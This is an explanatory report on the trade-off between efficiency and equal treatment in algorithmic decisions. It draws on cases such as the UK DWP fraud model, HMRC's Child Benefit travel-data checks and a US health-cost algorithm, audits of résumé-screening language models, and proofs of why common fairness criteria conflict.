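# Fairness versus efficiency in algorithmic decision-making: where equal treatment conflicts arise and how developers meet them

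## What efficiency and equal treatment mean in an algorithmic decision

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computed rule to decide, or help decide, how an organisation treats a person. Lenders use such rules to judge who will repay, employers to choose whom to interview, and welfare agencies to pick which claims to check. Organisations usually adopt these rules for efficiency, because a computed prediction may be more accurate than a clerk's, or cheaper, or available for a million cases at once. But the same prediction can lead an organisation to treat some people or groups worse than others without good reason. Researchers in "algorithmic fairness" try to define this problem precisely, measure it, and work out what must be given up to fix it.

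### From past cases to a decision

Since 2021, for example, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to screen requests for Universal Credit advances before it pays them. Universal Credit is the country's main working-age benefit, and claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment, then repay it later. DWP paid out 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Government auditors suspected around 100,000 fraudulent claims in the first year and a half after DWP began taking applications online.

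According to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model's training data pair the characteristics of earlier claims with a label recording the outcome of the advance request. Training finds the combinations of characteristics associated with fraud. For each new request, the model uses live claim data to calculate a risk score, which is the estimated probability that the request is fraudulent.

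Someone has to choose a threshold, and requests that score above it go to a DWP employee, who looks at the evidence and approves or declines them. DWP does not publish the threshold or how many requests the model flags. The employee does not see the score and is not told that a model picked the case. DWP also mixes in control cases so that employees cannot assume every case they review is suspicious.

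A flag here pauses payment while a reviewer checks the request, and legitimate requests that are flagged and then approved take a median of one day longer. In a written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department told an MP that it uses no AI model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. But it is testing another model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

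### Counting the errors

Any system that flags some people and not others can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Statisticians lay out these four outcomes in a table called a confusion matrix. The one below covers 100 imaginary requests, 10 of them fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 (true positives) | 18 (false positives) | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 (false negatives) | 72 (true negatives) | 76 |
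| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of requests that really are fraudulent, here 10%. The other rates all concern the 18 legitimate claimants in the top row, and they differ only in what one divides by:

- The false positive rate divides by all legitimate claimants: 18 out of 90, or 20%. An honest applicant would want to know this number, since it is the chance that the system stops someone like them.
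- The false discovery rate divides by everyone flagged: 18 out of 24, or 75%. This is the reviewer's number. Three of every four cases on the desk are innocent.
- The false positive share divides by everybody: 18 out of 100, or 18%. It measures how much wrongful checking a whole group has to put up with.

The same 18 people are 20% by one measure and 75% by the other, and both figures are correct. When two groups have different base rates, which group the system treats worse can depend on the measure used. Much of the technical literature on fairness criteria grew out of that fact.

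In the table's imaginary example, 25% of flags are correct, against 10% if staff had picked requests at random, so the model is 2.5 times better than chance. In *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering 2024–25, DWP likewise reports that its real model was 2.9 times better than a random control sample at finding fraud, meaning requests that a human reviewer refused. That is a real improvement, but most of the model's flags could still be wrong, as they are in the table, and the assessment gives ratios rather than the underlying rates.

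Moving the threshold changes every cell except the totals at the bottom. Suppose the department keeps the same model but raises the threshold, so that it flags only 10 requests, 4 of them fraudulent. False positives fall from 18 to 6, and missed frauds rise from 4 to 6. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad it is to delay an honest claimant compared with paying a dishonest one, which can't be determined from data on past claims.

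### Three things people call efficiency

When an organisation says that an algorithm made it more efficient, it may mean that predictions got more accurate, that each decision got cheaper, or that it now handles more cases. Often one of these improves without the others.

Accuracy can be misleading even on its own. The model in the table gets 78 of 100 requests right, but a rule that flagged nobody would get 90 right and catch no fraud. For this reason, agencies tend to report how many times more fraud a model finds than random checking would.

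Better prediction also does not guarantee a large saving. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reported a letter in which DWP's most senior official told MPs that the advances model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years from about 7,000 refused requests, or roughly £700 per refusal at most. According to the same letter, DWP's wider set of controls has indirectly prevented far more fraud. DWP has not disclosed what the model cost to build and run, so nobody outside the department can say whether the model, though nearly three times better than chance, has saved more than it cost.

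HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, provides the clearest example of one kind of efficiency rising while another falls. HMRC pays Child Benefit, and claimants generally have to live in the UK. It began matching its records against airline travel data to find people who seemed to have moved abroad. The scheme used data matching rather than a learned model, but staff still acted on the cases it flagged. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what happened when the scheme grew.

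In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that claimants still had jobs in the UK. This removed 12% of matches before anyone lost money. HMRC then suspended payments to 3,656 people while it asked for proof of residence. For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned on, so it used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. Between August and October it opened 23,794 enquiries, more than six times the pilot's number, in much less time.

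In the rollout, HMRC confirmed 38% of the investigated matches as ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. The auditors warn that the two stages are hard to compare. HMRC attributes the drop to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone, and the rollout's matching also reached back five years instead of one. For claimants, the difference was if anything larger than those percentages suggest, because the 54% is calculated from a group that includes people whom the payroll check had cleared before any suspension. Among claimants whose payments were stopped, 61% turned out to be ineligible in the pilot, whereas HMRC eventually cleared 59% in the rollout.

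The rollout did well by other measures. HMRC estimated gross savings of £60 million. But it also had to handle more than 22,500 phone calls, and some families went without a benefit they were entitled to, a harm the savings figure does not include.

### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

Equal treatment means applying the same rule to everyone, so that people who are alike in the relevant respects get the same decision whatever group they belong to. Equal outcomes means that groups receive the benefit or burden of the decision at similar rates. Equal treatment does not always produce equal outcomes, as the DWP model shows.

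In 2026 the IMA, a UK body that monitors the rights of EU citizens, looked into complaints that the model discriminated by nationality. After seeing classified material from DWP, the IMA was satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). The public has to take this on trust. If the IMA is right, a British and a Polish claimant with otherwise identical claims get the same score. Yet the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, presumably because their claims differ in other ways that the model uses.

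DWP could equalise the two rates by setting a higher threshold for non-UK nationals. But it would then no longer apply a single rule, and two people with the same score could be treated differently because of their nationality.

Whether the 2.27 is unfair depends partly on how reliable the flags were for each group. They were about as reliable for both. Reviewers refused flagged requests from non-UK nationals 0.97 times as often as those from UK nationals, a difference that chance could explain. The results for age look worse. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and those flags were correct only 0.58 times as often. DWP conceded that the model was not working as well as it expected for some age groups, and promised to retrain it.

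Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, similarly separates the fairness of a procedure from the justice of the distribution it produces, and argues that a procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable across groups. The nationality figures pass that test, at least for the people flagged, but the age figures fail it. Others would reject the test because it allows one group to bear more than twice the burden of checks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also distinguishes being treated as well as others from being treated as one should be. A parent whose Child Benefit stopped because of a flight record can object that they were not treated as they should be, even if HMRC made the same mistake equally often in every group.

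### Naming the conflict

By 2018 technology companies, professional bodies and parliamentary committees had published many sets of ethical principles for AI, nearly all of which endorsed fairness and social benefit. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) argued that such lists would not help anyone facing an actual decision, and proposed starting from where the principles conflict. This report concerns one of their four central tensions, between using algorithms to make "decisions and predictions more accurate" and "ensuring fair and equal treatment". They noted that an algorithm may improve overall accuracy and still discriminate against a subgroup that the data represent badly.

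They object that a list of principles can make a debate look settled when it has only been postponed. People read the same word differently, so agreement that "fairness" matters can hide deep political disagreement about what it is. Principles such as "AI for social good" are widely accepted because they commit nobody to very much. A principle that ignores conflicts with other values can also do damage. They give the example of a House of Lords committee's demand that any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life be able to explain its decisions fully. Taken literally, that would rule out a diagnostic tool that outperforms doctors and saves lives but cannot explain its decisions. A standard that doesn't acknowledge such a conflict may be unrealistically high, or may protect one value by sacrificing another without saying so.

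Some tensions between values can be resolved without sacrificing either one. In a longer companion report, *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) called a conflict a "true dilemma" when the values themselves clash, so that serving one always harms the other, as for Antigone, who cannot both bury her brother and obey the king. A "dilemma in practice" exists only because of the current limits of technology, time or money. An organisation facing one can deploy now and accept a trade-off, or wait and pay for research that might remove it. Some apparent conflicts are "false dilemmas", where another option was available but overlooked, as when a company declares that it must sacrifice privacy but has not studied the alternatives.

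The authors put certain clashes between definitions of fairness in the first category. They left the extent of the trade-off between accuracy and fairness as an empirical question. They also cautioned that the debate relied heavily on journalists' case studies and hypothetical scenarios, which may make some harms look more common than they are.

The HMRC episode fits the practical kind fairly well. The payroll check made the flags more accurate and spared eligible parents, so it served both accuracy and fair treatment. The obstacle to both was a shortage of experienced staff. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it accepted a lower volume of cases in order to treat people better. It restored the check, gave people a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension, and at first opened no more than 50 new cases a week.

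DWP's position is less clear. The department wrote in its fairness assessment that nobody yet knows whether an effective fraud model can always have matching disparities in flagging and in correctness. In the terms used in 2019, DWP cannot tell whether it faces a true dilemma or a practical one. It is retraining the model without knowing how much of the gap retraining can close.

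## How optimising a prediction leads to unequal treatment

How far a developer can close a gap between groups depends on what caused it. Training usually adjusts a model to make its predictions match the labels as closely as possible on average, without reference to groups. Even if nobody involved is prejudiced, differences between groups can arise from the label, the amount of data, the input variables or the threshold. Some of these differences result from mistakes that also make the model less useful to its owner, while others remain even when everything works as intended.

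### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run "care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such product, using rare access to its inputs and scores, along with data on the later health of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital.

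The software used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to give each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th. The label it was trained to predict was each patient's total medical cost in the following year. Using cost as the label was standard in the industry, since insurers already hold cost data and sicker people tend to cost more.

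The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers pointed to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust of doctors or worse treatment by them. Because spending understated Black patients' needs, a model that predicted spending accurately was bound to understate them too.

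The study's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Commentators such as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe this as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. In fact it comes from a simulation. The researchers swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. That required knowing everyone's actual health in the year to be predicted, which no model can. When they trained new models on the hospital's data with different labels, the Black share rose by less, though it still nearly doubled:

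| Label | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The model in the bottom row is worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, so whether it is less efficient depends on the programme's purpose.

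Human review only slightly increased the share of Black patients. They made up 19.2% of the patients doctors enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then developed a label that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

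Developers now check the prediction target more routinely. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) asks them whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a tool that compares candidate labels before anyone builds a full model. On the health-cost data, AEquity needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to identify the least biased label.

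Algorithms still often predict cost, sometimes for good reason. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, adjusts its payments to private insurers using a formula that predicts spending. In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) kept the formula's basic design and tested two ways of raising payments for minority groups to chosen levels. Both methods worked on data from 4.4 million people without compromising the formula's overall fit.

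To detect a bad target, a developer has to take people with the same score and compare groups on the outcome the organisation cares about. Comparing them on the label is not enough, because the cost software passed that test. Odd predictors can also suggest a bad target. The 2022 checklist describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis predicted stroke, apparently because both are signs that a person sees doctors often.

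### Labels that record someone's decision

Sometimes the label is itself a judgement. Hiring models may learn from past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings, and policing models from recorded crime, which depends on where police were looking. These models predict what the earlier decision-maker would have done. If managers underrated women, a model that accurately predicts the managers' ratings will underrate women too.

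DWP's model has a label of this kind, since a request counts as fraudulent when a reviewer refuses it. If reviewers were too quick to refuse non-UK nationals, the model would flag more of them, and the extra flags would look correct because they are checked against the reviewers' refusals. DWP found that flags were about equally reliable for both nationality groups, but that comparison could not reveal such a problem.

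When a label is biased, extra information can also make a model worse, although developers commonly assume that it can only help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows this for models that use arrests as a stand-in for crime. If two people have the same arrest record, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. Yet that person is more likely to be arrested again, so a model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will rate them as the greater risk, even though they probably offend less.

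In symbols, let Y be the true outcome (crime) and Y′ the label (arrest). X stands for the inputs the model already has, Z for the one under consideration, and Ŷ for the model's prediction of Y′ from both. Adding Z then changes the expected squared error, measured against the truth, by

E[Var(Ŷ | X)] − 2 E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)].

The first term is the extra spread that Z adds to the predictions for people who are alike on X, and it can't be negative. The second depends on how closely that spread matches the true outcomes. When the label is the true outcome, the second term is twice the first, so adding Z reduces the error or leaves it unchanged. But if the people whose predictions Z raises are no more likely to commit crimes, or are less likely to, the model is more accurate without Z.

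Developers rarely observe Y, the true outcome they want to predict. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used data on 25,918 real felony arrests from one US county, but had to simulate who went on to offend. Whether the model should include neighbourhood depended on how they assumed it was related to crime.

The best check is a measurement that doesn't depend on the decision-maker. For example, researchers have compared speeding tickets with speeds from mobile phone data, and drug arrests in Seattle with surveys and street observation. An agency that can't get such data could have a second reviewer judge a random sample of cases without seeing the first decision or, where possible, the person's group.

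### Groups with little or poor data

Training that minimises average error puts little weight on a small group. If 95% of the records come from one group, an improvement for its members counts 19 times as much as the same improvement for everyone else. This does limited harm if the inputs relate to the outcome in the same way for both groups. If they don't, the model mostly fits the majority's pattern, and its predictions for the minority may be consistently too high or too low.

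SCORE2, a European model of heart disease risk, may be an example of how optimising a prediction leads to unequal treatment. Its developers adjusted it to the average risk in each of four regions. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025) cites Dutch analyses in which the model performed worse for poorer people and those of non-Dutch origin.

Incomplete records can have a similar effect even when a group is large. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, describes asthma models whose error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for better-off ones. Relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others. Adding data from more poor children would probably not have fixed this if their records were equally incomplete.

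Developers can check for unequal treatment by measuring errors separately for each group, but the measurements are unreliable for small groups. If a test set has 50 legitimate claimants from a group and the system wrongly flags 10 of them, the false positive rate is 20%, give or take 11 percentage points. With 5,000 claimants and the same rate, the margin is about one point. Developers can also retrain the model several times, adding more of the group's records each time. If the group's error is still falling once all the records are used, more data would probably reduce it further.

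### Deleting the protected trait

Removing the protected trait from the inputs may not prevent unequal treatment. The health-cost software had no race variable, and DWP's model, according to the IMA, has no nationality variable or anything similar. The remaining inputs often include proxies, meaning variables that carry some of the same information. A postcode may be a clue to ethnicity, for example, and a career break to sex. Each clue may be weak, but a model can combine dozens of them.

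Deletion can also make predictions worse for the group it was meant to protect. Suppose a clinic offers a test to anyone whose risk of a disease is at least 10%. It has one measurement for each of 1,000 patients, and Group B gets the disease at lower readings than Group A.

| Group and reading | Patients | With the disease | True risk | Predicted risk without the group variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
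| A, low | 400 | 20 | 5% | 7% |
| A, high | 400 | 60 | 15% | 18% |
| B, low | 100 | 15 | 15% | 7% |
| B, high | 100 | 30 | 30% | 18% |

A model that uses the group variable predicts the true risks, so the clinic tests everyone except Group A patients with low readings. Without the variable, the model can only average over the groups. Of the 500 patients with low readings, 35 have the disease, so the model predicts a 7% risk for all 500 and the clinic tests none of them. Testing doesn't change for Group A, but the clinic now misses 15 of the 45 sick people in Group B.

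The model without the variable treats people with the same reading alike. But Group A patients with high readings get a test and Group B patients with low readings don't, although both have the same 15% risk. Which model treats people equally depends on whether being alike "in the relevant respects" means having the same reading or the same risk.

In practice the damage may be much smaller. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) used survey data on about 18,000 Americans to build two simple diabetes models, one with race and one without. The model without race clearly underestimated the risk of Asian patients and overestimated that of White patients. Yet 94% of people got the same screening recommendation from both models. Most of the rest were close to the threshold, where screening makes little difference either way. Using race improved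 the estimated overall benefit by only 0.2%.

Sometimes a developer can replace a trait such as race with the factor it stood in for. Older equations for kidney function gave Black patients a higher estimate than otherwise identical patients. Critics said this made Black patients look too healthy to need a transplant. Many hospitals responded by reporting the non-Black estimate for everyone, but this tended to underestimate Black patients' kidney function. Researchers later replaced race with cystatin C, a blood protein, and got roughly accurate estimates for both groups.

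Whether removing an informative variable helps depends largely on the label. Removal usually makes predictions less accurate for at least one group if the label is accurate, but it may bring them closer to the truth if the label is biased, as it may when a model that predicts arrests drops neighbourhood.

### Language models reading résumés without names

Proxies are especially hard to remove from free text, which is what language models read. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on 4,100 artificial résumés with no names. They wrote one neutral résumé for each of 100 real job advertisements from Singapore. They then made 40 versions of each résumé, covering four ethnicities and two genders, that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. A Malay candidate might volunteer at a mosque, and a male candidate might build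 computers.

The models could identify ethnicity and gender from these details with high accuracy, and they rated the candidates differently. In one test, each model scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group got the top score for a job. Averaged over the models, this rate differed by 6.3 percentage points between the best and worst groups. Chinese men tended to rank highest and Malay women lowest. In a second test, the models compared each version with the neutral résumé, and the groups' win rates differed by 6.5 points. Asking the models for a short explanation first did not reliably narrow either gap.

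Some of these details could be relevant to a job, such as a robotics club for an engineer. But in a smaller test where only the stated languages differed, and no job required a specific language, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested. The résumés deliberately used stereotypes, so the gaps show how sensitive the models are to such cues, not how much discrimination real applicants face.

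Languages were the strongest clue to ethnicity, but deleting that field may not hide a candidate's background. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine models on 620 Australian résumés that all listed only English, and the models still identified the intended background about 76% of the time from community work and interests. Scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100, so a model may be able to infer a trait without acting on it.

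The two results may be more compatible than they look. When only top scores are counted, a candidate can lose a place by one point, but the same would happen if an employer shortlisted only the top scorers.

Chen and Xiao also found that some audits create the bias they report. When they made models choose between two résumés, minority candidates appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. The gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie. Tan and colleagues allowed ties and ran each comparison in both orders, so the gaps they found need another explanation.

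When names stay on the résumé, the direction of racial bias depends on the model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except for a typically Black or White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Either preference violates equal treatment, and deleting the names would fix this particular problem.

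Gaps can also vary with what a model is asked. Most of the later models in that study preferred women when choosing whom to call back. But when Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for matched résumés, all five gave the male versions 1% to 3% more. Some of that gap came from gendered descriptions, such as "decisive" and "empathetic", that the researchers had added along with the names.

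A developer who suspects that some inputs are proxies for a protected trait can train a second model to predict the trait from the inputs. If that model succeeds, the inputs contain information about the trait. To find out whether the decision system uses that information, the developer then has to change the suspected proxies, hold everything else fixed and see whether the decisions change.

### One threshold, different levels of risk

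Even with a sound label, plenty of data and accurate scores, two groups may differ in how many of their members score above the threshold. Coots and colleagues illustrate this with a lung cancer model and participants in a large US screening trial. The recommended threshold for a scan is a 2% risk.

| Group | Share above the 2% threshold | Share of people with cancer who fall below it | Threshold that would select 62% |
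|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 13% | 2.0% |
| Black | 74% | 10% | about 2.6% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 44% | 1.2% |
| Asian | 35% | 28% | 1.2% |

Here a single threshold produces very different screening rates and shares of missed cancers. Equalising the screening rates would require the thresholds in the last column. Coots and colleagues argue that this would harm the minority groups themselves. They assume that at a 2% risk, the expected benefits of a scan just offset its drawbacks for the patient, which include anxiety and sometimes unnecessary surgery. With separate thresholds, some Black patients who would benefit from a scan would miss out, while some Asian and Hispanic patients would get scans that probably do them more harm than good.

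That argument is fairly convincing for medical screening, where the same person receives the benefits and the harms. It is less convincing for fraud checks. An honest claimant gains little from having a payment delayed, so a higher threshold for a heavily checked group would not harm its honest members. It would disadvantage the department, which would miss more fraud, and people in other groups, who would still be checked at scores where members of this group were not.

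Developers can identify this cause mainly by ruling out the others. If scores match actual outcomes in every group, and the developer has good reason to trust the outcome measure, any remaining gap in selection rates comes from differences between the groups' risk distributions. The next section proves which fairness criteria must then conflict.

### Which gaps a repair can close

A poor target, a biased label and thin data all make a model worse at its intended task, so fixing them can make it both fairer and more accurate. Getting better labels or records usually takes time and money. The exception is when the organisation does want to predict what the label measures. A health system that runs its programme purely to find expensive patients would find them less accurately if it predicted illness instead.

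Some proxies for group membership help predict the outcome, while others don't. An employer can ignore a hobby that has no bearing on job performance without losing accuracy. A lender has more reason to keep using a postcode that helps predict repayment, because dropping it would make the predictions less accurate. When groups actually differ in risk, better modelling won't make their selection rates equal.

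DWP may have both kinds of gap. Its flags were less reliable for older claimants, so a better model could spare honest people a delay and save reviewers time. But a better model probably wouldn't close the nationality gap, unless that gap comes from reviewers' biased decisions.

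## Which fairness criteria conflict, and why they cannot all be met

DWP's fraud model roughly satisfies one common fairness criterion, that flags are equally reliable across nationalities, but violates another, that each nationality is flagged at the same rate. Some fairness criteria contradict each other whenever two groups have different base rates. The proof takes only school algebra, but it needs exact definitions.

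### Five definitions

Let Y = 1 mean that a person actually has the property the organisation wants to predict, such as having committed fraud, and let Ŷ = 1 mean that the system flags them. S is the person's risk score and A is their group. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the probability that the system flags a member of group a.

Demographic parity requires the same flag rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

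Demographic parity rests on the moral claim that groups should share a benefit or burden in proportion to their numbers. Its formula leaves out Y, the actual outcome, so it doesn't account for whether the people flagged committed fraud. Even a system that never made a mistake would violate the criterion if one group committed fraud at a higher rate. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers the criterion well suited to hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

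Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compares only people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

This equalises false positive rates when y = 0 and true positive rates when y = 1. The aim is for people who behave the same way to run the same risk of being flagged, so an honest claimant should not face more checks because other members of her group commit fraud. A perfect predictor always meets this criterion, but a model that works well only for the majority does not.

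Calibration starts from the score and asks how often the outcome follows:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every score s.

If 30% of UK nationals with a certain score turn out to be fraudulent, 30% of non-UK nationals with that score should too. A stricter version of this criterion also requires the score to be 0.3. The moral claim is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Otherwise, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

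Predictive parity makes the same demand of flags:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b).

Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the probability that a flag is correct. The argument for equalizing it across groups is that a flag should be equally strong evidence against anyone. A calibrated score can still produce unequal PPVs. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and the flagged members of one group mostly score around 55% while those of the other score around 90%. Even if every score is accurate, flags will be right far more often in the second group.

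Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, begin with a measure d(x, y), between 0 and 1, of how much two people differ for the task at hand. M(x) is the set of probabilities with which person x gets each possible decision. They require that

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the statistical distance between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, D is simply the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a loan can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

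This criterion expresses equal treatment as a formula, and it was proposed partly because parity between groups can hide unfairness to individuals. For example, an employer could interview 10% of men and 10% of women, but choose the best-qualified men and pick the women at random.

The hard part is choosing d. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) calls the definition appealing but questions what "similar" means, and mentions a proposal to let a human arbiter decide. For the clinic that offered tests by disease risk, for example, d could compare either readings or risks.

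Individual fairness also implies demographic parity when the two groups contain similar mixes of people, as measured by d. For groups that differ, Dwork and colleagues offer techniques for enforcing parity while keeping as much individual fairness as possible.

### The arithmetic behind the conflict

Three of the rates above are tied together by the base rate. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them have the property. The system correctly flags a share of these, the true positive rate (TPR), which gives TPR × pN correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At a PPV of 80%, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the property gives the false positive rate (FPR):

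FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Chouldechova used this identity to show why the criteria conflict. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The identity involves only counting, so it holds for any system, including a human one.

Here is an example with base rates of 50% and 20%:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
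| People with the property | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |

The system flags the same share of true cases in both groups, and its flags are equally likely to be correct in each. But an innocent member of Group 1 is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as an innocent member of Group 2.

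Suppose the developer lowers Group 1's false positive rate to 5% without missing any more true cases. The system now wrongly flags 25 people in Group 1 instead of 100, so 400 of its 425 flags are correct and the PPV rises to about 94%. Equalised odds now holds, but predictive parity doesn't. Members of Group 2 can object that flags on them are wrong 20% of the time, compared with 6% in Group 1.

The developer could instead keep the PPV at 80% in both groups and accept different true positive rates. With a false positive rate of 5%, the true positive rate in Group 1 would have to fall to 20%, so the system would miss 400 of the 500 true cases. The developer can make any two of these three rates equal across the groups, but the third will then differ.

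Demographic parity also conflicts with the other criteria. The system in the table flags 50% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2. In general, the flag rate equals p × TPR/PPV, so groups with the same TPR and PPV but different base rates can't have the same flag rate. The flag rate also equals p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If equalised odds holds and base rates differ, the flag rates can match only when TPR and FPR are equal. The flags are then no better than random selection, because a guilty person is no more likely to be flagged than an innocent one.

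### The theorem for risk scores

The identity applies to flags, but many systems produce a score and leave the decision to someone else. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a matching result for scores. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in the stricter sense, so that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance in every group.
- People who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
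- People who don't have it also get the same average score in both groups.

The second and third conditions extend equalised odds from flags to scores. According to the theorem, no score can satisfy all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people without the property and y the average score of people with it. In a calibrated system, 30% of the people who score 0.3 have the property, and so on for every other score. Adding up over all scores, a group's average score must equal its base rate p. But that average is also (1 − p)x + py, since a share p of the group has the property. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

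x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

The other two conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y. If their base rates differ, then so does p/(1 − p), and the equation can hold for both groups only if 1 − y is zero. Then y = 1 and x = 0, so everyone with the property scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

The proof holds however the scores are produced, whether or not the method uses group membership. It applies to a doctor's estimates as much as to software. If more women than men carry a disease, any imperfect way of estimating who is a carrier must violate at least one of the conditions.

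Perfect prediction of human behaviour is unrealistic. Equal base rates do occur, but they only make it possible to satisfy all three conditions. Giving everyone the base rate as their score would satisfy them, but the score would be useless for telling people apart. Whether a more informative score can also satisfy them depends on the data.

### What the theorem leaves open

Improving one measure doesn't always make another worse. Suppose the developer in the example builds a more accurate model, with a TPR and PPV of 90% in both groups. The false positive rates fall to 10% and 2.5%. Every measure has improved, predictive parity still holds, and the gap in false positive rates has narrowed from 15 percentage points to 7.5. One group's false positive rate is still four times the other's, because when PPV and TPR match across groups, the ratio of false positive rates depends only on the base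 rates.

A system may also satisfy the criteria approximately when base rates are close. If the base rates were 22% and 20%, a system with a TPR and PPV of 80% in both groups would have false positive rates of 5.6% and 5%, a difference few people would object to.

Kleinberg and colleagues also worked out how far approximation can go. Suppose a score satisfies all three conditions to within a small proportion ε. Then either the base rates differ by no more than f(ε), or the score is close to perfect, in that people with the property average at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. Here

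f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

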